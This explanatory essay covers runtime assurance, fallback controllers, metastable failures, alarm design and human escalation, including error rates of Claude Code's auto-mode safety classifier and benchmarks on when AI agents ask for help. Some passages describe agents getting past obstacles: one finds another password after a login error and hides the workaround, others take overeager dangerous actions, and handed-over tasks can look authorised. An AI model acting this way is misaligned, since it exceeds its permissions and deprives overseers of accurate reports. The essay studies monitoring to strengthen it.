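Runtime assurance uses the recoverable set to make an untrusted controller safe to use. One common form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, according to a dissertation by Crenshaw (2008). It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, which normally runs the system
- a trusted fallback, simple enough for engineers to verify
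- a monitor, which checks whether the fallback could still recover the system
- a switch, which gives control to the fallback before the system leaves the recoverable set.

Engineers have to verify the last three parts but not the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification doesn't get harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. This is a large advantage with AI models, which developers often replace. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller, and present runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

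The switch has to allow for delays. Suppose the monitor checks the car every half-second and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to work. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 10 metres before the next check, 6 more before the brakes work, and another 25 before it stops. The monitor can let the untrusted controller continue only if the wall is at least 41 metres away. If the controller could speed up before the next check, the required distance is longer.

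If the fallback starts braking only 20 metres from the wall, the car still hits it, at about 9 metres a second instead of 20. Switching to the fallback at 200 metres would prevent the crash, but a car that brakes whenever it is within 200 metres of a wall is useless in a city.

Engineers face the same choice when they estimate the recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an estimate that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the system switch away from its better controller sooner than necessary. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, which makes each check fast, but for complicated systems the result is often much smaller than the true set. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the system's current state. This copes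 better with changing conditions, but the simulation takes more computing and becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

Jäger and colleagues combine the two. They calculate safe regions for many different conditions beforehand, and the monitor then puts together those that fit the current conditions. They tested this on a wheeled, path-following robot whose controller had learned by imitation. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

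### A fallback that pilots would leave on

F-16 fighter jets have a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student's instructor, in another aircraft, had noticed the danger in time and called "recover" three times over the radio, but could not control the student's jet.

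Auto GCAS has to act late enough not to annoy a pilot who is awake and flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Their ranking of requirements also put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", even though the system was designed to avoid collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A fallback that acts too early can therefore make a system less safe if its users can disable it.

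The designers also had to decide when to return control to the pilot. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the jet is clear of the ground. A system that returns control as soon as the state looks safe may switch back and forth rapidly. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out machinery. Some systems instead keep the fallback in control for a fixed time, or until a person has assessed the problem. Claude Code's auto mode similarly goes back to asking the user after repeatedly blocking actions.

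A system cannot recover by itself if the fault also affects its fallback. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act when a component it relies on has failed. The pilot then has no automatic protection. Even a fallback with no fault may no longer suit the system. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system behaves, so a fallback designed for the undamaged system may not work.

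### Stopping safely without returning to normal

A fallback can make a system safe without making it useful again. A driverless car may be unable to finish its trip because of a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or because it has left the conditions it was designed for. It should then enter a minimal risk condition. BSI, Britain's standards body, defines this in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

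The definition doesn't fix where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance for the United Nations' rules on automated driving, in which the options include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. These options are not equally safe. Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre on technology and law, distinguishes the condition a car can attain from the one it should attain. If a fault in the driving system leaves a car able only to stop in its lane, that stop is the best the system can do, even though people may reasonably have expected the car to reach an empty shoulder beside it.

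A stop that is safe for one car can also be a poor outcome for a fleet. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request remote confirmation before they proceed. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion.

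Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. An emergency like this can therefore cut cars off from the people who are supposed to help them. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS observed that people might have to free particular cars before others to clear such a jam. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

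Software engineers use a circuit breaker to stop one failing service from disrupting others. Suppose an online shop uses a separate service to process payments. If half the recent calls to that service have failed, the breaker "opens", and for 30 seconds the shop makes no calls and queues its orders. The breaker then lets one trial call through. If the call works, normal service resumes, and if it fails, the shop waits again.

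A circuit breaker acts only after some calls have failed, whereas a Simplex switch must act before any harm occurs. The breaker therefore suits failures that people can tolerate for a few seconds. It can also try a call to test whether the problem has gone, because one failed payment call does little harm. A driverless car can't safely test its sensors by driving, so after a serious fault it may need a person to check or collect it.

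The breaker also takes load off the failing service. Without one, the shop's repeated calls could keep the service down.

### Failures that keep themselves going

In a metastable failure, a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced this as a common description of failures that can look different and that engineers had called retry storms, death spirals or cascading failures, among other names. Brooker (2021), a software engineer, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

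Retries are the easiest cause to understand. For example, a server might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 700. If a client gets no answer within two seconds, it abandons that attempt and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The server handles attempts in the order they arrive and cannot detect which ones the clients have abandoned.

Now demand jumps to 1,200 a second. The queue grows by 200 a second, and after 10 seconds it holds 2,000 requests, or two seconds of work. From then on, answers arrive too late, and clients start to send retries. If the spike had lasted only five seconds, the queue would have cleared by itself. Once nearly every attempt times out, the end of the spike no longer solves the problem:

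| Stage | New requests per second | Attempts per request | Load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 700 | 1 | 700 | The server keeps up |
| Demand jumps | 1,200 | 1, rising to 3 | 1,200, rising to 3,600 | The queue grows |
| Demand returns to normal | 700 | 3 | 2,100 | The queue still grows |
| Engineers cut demand to 500 | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | The queue still grows |
| Engineers cut demand to 300 | 300 | 3 | 900 | The queue shrinks |
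| The queue has cleared | 700 | 1 | 700 | The server keeps up |

The server can handle 700 requests a second when each takes one attempt, but not when each takes three. With three attempts per request, the load falls below the server's capacity of 1,000 attempts a second only when demand falls below 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 requests a second. The system doesn't reduce demand by itself, so someone has to. During the overload, the server works at full speed, but on attempts that clients have already abandoned.

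The calculation also shows why engineers often restart systems in this state. After 10 minutes at a load of 2,100, the queue holds about 660,000 attempts. Cutting demand to 300 would shrink the queue by only 100 attempts a second, so clearing it would take nearly two hours. A restart can empty the queue at once. But clients will still be sending retries, so engineers usually need to limit demand as well, or the queue may build up again.

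An operator could avoid the problem by never accepting more than 333 requests a second, but would then need three times as many servers. Most operators accept some vulnerability because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the operator can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times the load it can handle.

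Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in depth. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers directly reduced load in over 55% of cases. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one lasted over three days. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable. The survey shows that these failures are a serious problem even for companies with very capable engineers, but it can't establish how common they are overall, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages and often leave out details.

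### Why good parts can make a bad whole

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) connects these failures to Dijkstra's idea. It defines a measure of how far each part of a system is from its good states, such as the amount of excess work in a server's queue. A part is stabilising if it brings this measure down to zero whenever its surroundings behave well enough. The server in the example is stabilising because it clears its queue if fewer than 1,000 attempts arrive each second. The clients' retry software is also stabilising, because it has nothing to retry if answers arrive on time.

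The clients and the server each need the other to be working well before they can recover. When neither is, the clients' attempts to recover overload the server, and the server's late answers cause more attempts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires such a cycle, in which each part can push the next away from its good states. Testing each part by itself would not reveal the cycle.

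A cycle doesn't always produce a failure, because it also depends on the order in which the parts do their work. In a simulation with a capacity of 35 requests per step and a normal load of 30, a small surge passed harmlessly, but a larger one caused a permanent collapse. Making clients wait longer after each failed attempt prevented the collapse. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to put retries in a separate queue and serve new requests first, which avoids the extra waiting. An operator could also limit retries. If they could never exceed 10% of new requests, the load in the earlier example could not go above 770 at normal demand.

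These fixes are simple once someone has found the cycle, but finding it in a large system is hard. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and imitation services to predict when a service will be vulnerable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a modest first step, and say that software teams have good tools against other kinds of failure but no equivalent for metastable ones.

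### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows three ways automatic recovery can fail. It affected AWS's Northern Virginia region from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 pm the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened in unusual detail.

The outage began in the software that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, so that the work can continue if one fails. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, a much newer one had taken effect, and it overwrote that one. Another Enactor, which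 was clearing out old plans, then deleted the plan that the slow one had just applied.

DynamoDB's address record for the region was now empty, so customers and other AWS services could not make new connections. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply any plan. In Dijkstra's terms, this was an illegitimate state that the system could not leave by itself. Engineers identified the problem at 12:38 am. By 1:15 am they had repaired some internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery, and by 2:25 am they had manually restored the addresses. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am.

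The management software for EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, needs DynamoDB to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes. Without a lease, a server keeps running its existing virtual computers but cannot start new ones. Leases had been expiring since the outage began. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 am, the software started to renew them across the region, but there were so many that the renewals timed out. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

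AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the original cause was gone and the software still made no progress. AWS had no established recovery procedure for it, so engineers proceeded carefully. They tried several measures and took nearly two hours to find ones that worked. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management machines, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases 74 minutes later, by 5:28 am.

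The recovery then caused more trouble. The system that sends network settings to new virtual computers had a large backlog, so some computers went into service before their settings arrived. AWS's network load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, use health checks to remove faulty machines. The missing settings made healthy machines alternately fail and pass these checks, so the load balancers kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service.

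Customers began to see connection errors at 5:30 am, but AWS's monitoring did not detect the problem until 6:52 am. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off automatic failover. All the healthy machines came back into service and the errors stopped. It is unclear whether the health checks would have settled by themselves, because the backlog of network settings lasted until 10:36 am. Engineers began lifting the limits on EC2 requests at 11:23 am. EC2 was working normally by 1:50 pm, and engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 pm.

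Each problem needed its own remedy. Limiting incoming work would not have restored the deleted addresses, and repairing the addresses did not clear the queue of expired leases. People had to switch off a protective mechanism for the load balancers because it was removing healthy machines. The mechanism was doing more harm than good at the time, though switching it off left customers with less protection against real faults for four and a half hours.

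Afterwards, AWS disabled the DynamoDB Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing error and add protection against incorrect plans. It said it would cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and make the system that sends network settings accept less work when its queue is long. It also planned to test the recovery process for EC2 leases. With the cap, a load balancer may keep some broken machines in service when many really have failed. That risk is probably worth accepting, because many failed checks at once can also mean that the checks are wrong.

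### Signs that a system cannot recover alone

Lack of progress is the most general sign that a system cannot recover by itself. A stuck system is often very busy, so measures of activity can be misleading. It's better to measure the system's distance from normal, such as the number of servers without a lease. If that distance stays the same or grows while the system works at full speed, more time is unlikely to help.

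Repeated retries are an earlier warning. A few are normal, because retrying is a good response to a brief fault. In the worked example, though, attempts per new request rise from 1 towards 3 as the system gets stuck. Someone who watched only the total load might mistake the extra attempts for a rise in demand and look for the cause in the wrong place.

Oscillation is easy to miss because an average can hide it. A machine that alternately passes and fails its health checks may look half healthy on average, when in fact the software keeps removing and restoring it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied a similar failure at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. An alarm set to go off only on complete failure would miss this, because the system never fails completely, even though it never settles.

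A system has exhausted its control when it is doing everything it can and its state is still getting worse. Examples are a car with its brakes fully on and too little road left to stop, and a service that has started every spare server and still has a growing queue. The amount of control left can give a warning before this point. If a car normally uses a third of its braking power on a certain hill and today needs 90%, something is wrong even though it is still slowing down.

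The last sign is a fallback that depends on whatever has failed. During the AWS outage, Redshift, a data warehouse service, responded to expired credentials by trying to replace the computers its databases ran on. EC2 could not start new computers, so the replacements stalled and left the databases unavailable. Engineers finished restoring them at 4:05 am on 21 October, long after the main outage was over. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account data then blocked legitimate users. The site could bypass that system if the system gave no valid response, but not if it returned wrong answers.

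People can look for this kind of dependence before anything fails by listing what each fallback needs and which faults would make those things unavailable. The other signs appear only while the system is running, and a healthy system can show some of them briefly. In the retry example, a queue of up to two seconds' work clears without help once the spike ends, so a growing queue alone is not enough reason to call someone.

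## How to tell that a person is needed

Supervisors can find out that a system needs a person in three ways: a monitor raises an alarm, the system escalates, or somebody notices a problem.

A monitor compares measurements with what its designers consider normal. It can run continuously, but it misses anything that nobody thought to measure. In the AWS outage of October 2025, customers got connection errors for 82 minutes before the company's monitoring detected the problem. An alarm also helps only if someone reads it. In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital overlooked automated emails that pointed to a serious fault.

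Escalation can use information that an outside monitor lacks. An agent that finds two files with the same name can ask the user which one they mean. Escalation fails when the system is wrong but detects no uncertainty. It also fails when the fault blocks the request, as when San Francisco's power cut knocked out the phone networks that driverless cars use to reach their remote staff.

People can notice problems that nobody specified, such as a refund that looks odd to the customer who received it. But they miss rare faults among routine events, and AI agents give them far more to watch. Mitchell and colleagues add that parts of an agent's record can change or disappear, and that users may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent changed its plan.

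### False alarms, misses and delay

Any alarm needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but causes more misses. In a running system, a fault that continues keeps producing evidence, so waiting makes the supervisor more certain. Waiting also gives the fault longer to do damage, and many misses are faults that were detected too late.

Engineers therefore often decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then look for the detector with the shortest delay. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to AI systems after release. Someone first has to reduce a complicated workflow to a number they can track over time, and no single number suits every system. For an agent, it might be the share of commands that fail or the number of refunds it pays in an hour.

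### Adding up small deviations

A fault may raise a measurement by too little for any single reading to look alarming. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small excesses. After each measurement x, it updates a running sum S:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

The alarm goes off when the sum S reaches the threshold h. The reference value k usually lies halfway between the normal level and the level that engineers want to detect. Readings below k lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long quiet period can't push it so low that it hides a later fault.

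Suppose a shop's refund agent normally pays about 4 damage claims an hour, and the owner wants to detect a rise to 8. The reference value k is then 6. In this invented series, a fraud begins in hour 7:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims paid (x) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Running sum (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

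With h at 3, the alarm goes off in hour 4, when the shop is merely busy. With h at 6, it goes off in hour 9, the third hour of the fraud, and with h at 9 it goes off in hour 11. A limit on single hours would do worse, because it would have to be above 9 to ignore the busy hour, and the fraud never pushes the count that high.

Raising h greatly reduces false alarms and delays detection only modestly. During the fraud, the sum grows by about 2 an hour, so each extra 3 in h delays the alarm by about an hour and a half. If honest claims arrive independently, at an average of 4 an hour, each extra 3 also makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer.

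With this k, if the fraud raised the average only from 4 to 5.5, the sum would tend to fall back to zero, and the alarm might not go off for a very long time. A lower k would catch the smaller rise but cause more false alarms.

*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) credits George Moustakides with proving, in 1986, that a form of this detector is optimal. It has the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, provided engineers know how the measurements behave before and after the fault. For a new kind of failure, they don't know how the measurements behave afterward.

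Even an optimal rule for raising an alarm can't make up for poor measurements. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested several detectors on 2,700 AI-written texts, 943 of which contained false or unsupported passages. The detectors read each text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and had to raise an alarm when such a passage began. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens outside these passages, every detector caught the start of fewer than a third of them. When the best detectors did catch one, they took 11 to 13 tokens to react, although the theoretical minimum was about 1.3. Most of their advantage over a simple detector came from scoring each token better, and only about a quarter came from adding up evidence over time.

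Itkin also points out that repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A text in the test had about 120 tokens. If the check on each token has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a sound text of that length has a 70% chance of at least one. To keep the chance for the whole text at 1%, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a session.

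### The two stages of auto mode's classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors of both when it introduced auto mode:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
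|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 invented attempts to send out private data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the classifier miss about 10 more of every 100 overeager actions. The second stage never examines actions that the first stage let through, so it can't catch any that should have been blocked.

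Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how disruptive false alarms are. A wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to continue without disturbing anyone, which is a reason to tolerate more than 40 needless blocks. But a classifier that blocked one harmless action in 12 would make long tasks tiresome, and users might go back to running the agent with no checks.

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing from the test, and they may be the hardest to catch. The classifier missed 11% in the later experiment with paid testers, which used deliberately obvious commands, so the two results are compatible.

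### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds low, but it applies to every harmless action, and nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. This rate is an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't report the real one. In a million actions:

- 100 are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier blocks about 4,000 of them.

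Only 83 of the 4,083 blocks are then correct, or about 1 in 49. In general, if a share d of actions is dangerous, the detector misses a share m of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then:

share of alarms that are real = d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + f(1 − d)]

The share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how rare dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, about two-thirds of the same classifier's alarms would be real. Reducing misses hardly helps when danger is rare, because even a classifier that caught all 100 dangerous actions in the example would raise only 1 real alarm in 41. To make half of the original classifier's alarms real without catching more dangerous actions, engineers would have to cut its false-alarm rate about fifty-fold, to 1 in 12,000.

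A person who had to answer all these alarms would learn to dismiss them, with good reason. This is the best argument for having a machine respond first and calling a person only after further evidence. Auto mode calls the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three false blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions if they were independent. But false blocks tend to come together, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's storage will block every attempt to use it. The limit of 20 is easier to reach by accident, since an agent doing only harmless work would get there after about 5,000 checked actions at the same rate.

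### How automation hides trouble

Automation can hide a fault by correcting its effects. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, lost power in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot held the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further left. The proper correction was to use the rudder, which the autopilot could not do and the captain did not do.

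While the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed, the autopilot reached the limit of its control and the aircraft began to roll. The captain switched the autopilot off, which removed its correction, and the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Everybody survived, but two people were seriously injured. American accident investigators blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

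The angle of the wings was a poor warning sign because the autopilot was there to keep it normal. The position of the control wheel was much better because it showed how much control the autopilot had left. For a coding agent, a count of retries and workarounds could serve the same purpose. An agent that gets a login error and finds another password may finish the task on time and leave no sign of the workaround in the result.

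A problem can also go unnoticed because each step looks normal. Suppose an agent's refunds rise by 2% a week, and an alarm goes off only if they rise by 10% in a week. The alarm will never go off, although refunds will nearly triple in a year. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would catch the drift. The baseline then needs updating when the business really changes, and somebody has to check that the new baseline doesn't include the drift.

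A record of single actions may not show the pattern they form. When Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models, it could examine individual actions but not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. If one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction looks like a user request in the second agent's record, so a task that nobody authorised can appear authorised. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results come back.

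Supervisors can also read an AI model's written reasoning to see what it is doing, but they should not rely on it too heavily, because it is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

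### When there are too many alarms

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had plenty of warnings before an explosion on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed the refinery. A valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Operators kept feeding liquid into the vessel for hours. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, one of the pipes broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

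In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the control-room displays gave no overview of the process. Most of the alarms may well have been correct, but they were set off by consequences of the same blockage, and the operators needed to know about the blockage itself.

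Adding alarms would have made this worse, because a single fault that spreads through a plant can set off an alarm at every point it reaches. Designers should group the alarms that share a likely cause, hold back those that follow from an earlier one, and show which came first. Each step carries a risk, since an alarm that usually follows from another may occasionally have a separate cause. Comparing the flows into and out of the vessel would also have helped, because much more liquid was entering than leaving, whatever the valve's indicator showed.

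AI may add to operators' workload. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that decision-support systems in power, water and other infrastructure can produce a continuous stream of alerts that delays their responses or leads operators to misread important information.

### Warning signs before a failure

Ideally, a supervisor would know that a system is becoming fragile before anything goes wrong. One possible sign is slower recovery from small disturbances. For example, a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second clears a backlog of 300 in one second when 700 new ones arrive each second. At 900 new requests a second, the same backlog takes 3 seconds to clear, and at 990 it takes 30. The slow recovery shows that the server has little spare capacity left, even though it still answers every request.

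Researchers who study ecosystems and climate call this slower recovery from disturbances critical slowing down. As recovery slows, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, and measurements vary more overall because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. A monitor can therefore look for the slowdown in ordinary data without waiting for one clear disturbance.

There is some evidence for this from power grids. In 2012 the engineers Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth found signs of critical slowing down in measurements from before the blackout of August 1996 in western North America. But they already knew that the grid had failed, and studying past disasters can make the signs seem more reliable than they are. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed this in the same year by simulating populations that sometimes collapsed purely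 by chance, with no gradual loss of stability. When they looked only at the simulations that ended in collapse, the usual warning signs often appeared anyway.

The signs also fail when a system doesn't approach its limit gradually. If demand on the server jumps from 700 to 1,200 requests a second, backlogs will clear quickly right up to the jump. The October 2025 AWS outage began when two programs acted in an unlucky order, which a trend in recovery times probably wouldn't have predicted. There is little reason to expect slower recovery before an agent deletes a database, either. Greater variation can also have harmless causes, such as a holiday sale.

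Slower recovery is a good reason to reduce load or look more closely, especially in systems with queues or other measurable reserves. If recovery has not slowed, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Do AI agents ask when they should?

In principle, an agent can decide whether to escalate to a person by weighing the cost of a wrong action against the cost of the person's time (*Act or Escalate?*, 2026). If a mistake would cost $500 and a person's attention costs $10, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. An agent that puts the chance at 1% when it is really 10% will go ahead when it should ask. The right moment to ask also depends on how busy the person is and what the other agents are doing, because one agent's question uses attention that another agent may need more (*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, 2026).

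Agents ask for help in ordinary use. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Asking more on harder tasks is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

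Testing whether an agent asks for help at the right moments requires tasks in which those moments are known. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people remove or obscure 3 to 5 essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A database task might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. The table shows how often each model succeeded within three attempts, first with all the facts and then when it had to ask for the missing ones. The "gaps found" columns give the share of missing facts that the model asked about.

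| Model | Database: all facts | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps found | Software: all facts | Software: had to ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

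Success rates collapsed partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass the test. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each gap would find all of a typical task's 3.8 gaps in about 15% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 40% of the time, which is close to the best result in the table. The share of gaps found is therefore a better measure of judgement than the success rate, but it is still low. The agents also wasted many questions. Roughly half of most models' questions were about a real gap, and on software tasks, only about a quarter of Claude's were.

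Most gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks from the description alone, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Asking questions at the start therefore does not replace escalating later. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its success rate rose, including on a type of task that was not in its training. Companies have since released stronger models than the four in the table, and the figures may not apply to them.

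Missing permission is a different problem from missing facts, because an agent can know exactly how to delete a file and still need to ask whether it may. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on both problems, using 156 short scenarios about files, messages, purchases and similar matters. In the main test, each model judged a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In a second test, the models worked through 48 of the same scenarios with simulated tools.

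All ten models asked less often when they had to act than when they only had to judge what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two tests differed in several ways. When the models had to act, they also had to work out the action for themselves, and nothing mentioned permission. Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference caused the drop, but the result is still a strong reason not to judge an agent's caution by asking it what it would do.

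Agreement with human judgement can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky-sounding words, and it agreed with the three student annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But across 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs (19%). The models' decisions changed in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

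The models did much better with written rules. Three of them scored between 97.3% and 100% when given a policy that specified when to act and when to ask. The cases were simple and mostly artificial, so real policies will produce more errors. Still, "ask before you permanently delete anything" is probably a much better instruction than "ask when you're unsure", because the agent can follow it without recognising its own uncertainty. If the action would do serious harm, a barrier that forces the agent to ask is better still.

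The answer also has to fit the question. When the agents asked something, Pochampally replied with a fixed "yes, go ahead". This worked for 97.5% of simple requests for permission but for only a third of questions about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer a question like "now or after the meeting?"

### How often to check a long run

People can schedule checks at fixed points in a long task in case alarms and escalation both fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for how far apart these checks may be. The paper calls a check an anchor if it brings in information or judgement from outside the system's own record.

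Outside information matters because a correct run and an incorrect one can leave identical records. Suppose a coding agent must update one service, which it reaches through a nickname. If the nickname points to a different service, every command and response may look the same as in a correct run. Monitors that read only the record can't tell the two runs apart, no matter how many are added. A person or a trusted source has to confirm which service the nickname refers to.

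The spacing rule divides the task into units, such as one cycle of editing and testing code. Let p be the lowest chance that a unit is correct, given that all the units before it were. The chance that L units in a row are correct is then at least p multiplied by itself L times, or pᴸ. If people want this to be at least τ before each check, the longest permitted stretch is:

L = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down

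With p at 0.95 and τ at 0.5, people should check after every 13 units. Raising p to 0.99 extends this to 68 units, while keeping p at 0.95 and raising τ to 0.9 shortens it to 2. The rule doesn't require the units to be independent, which helps because an agent's mistakes are rarely independent.

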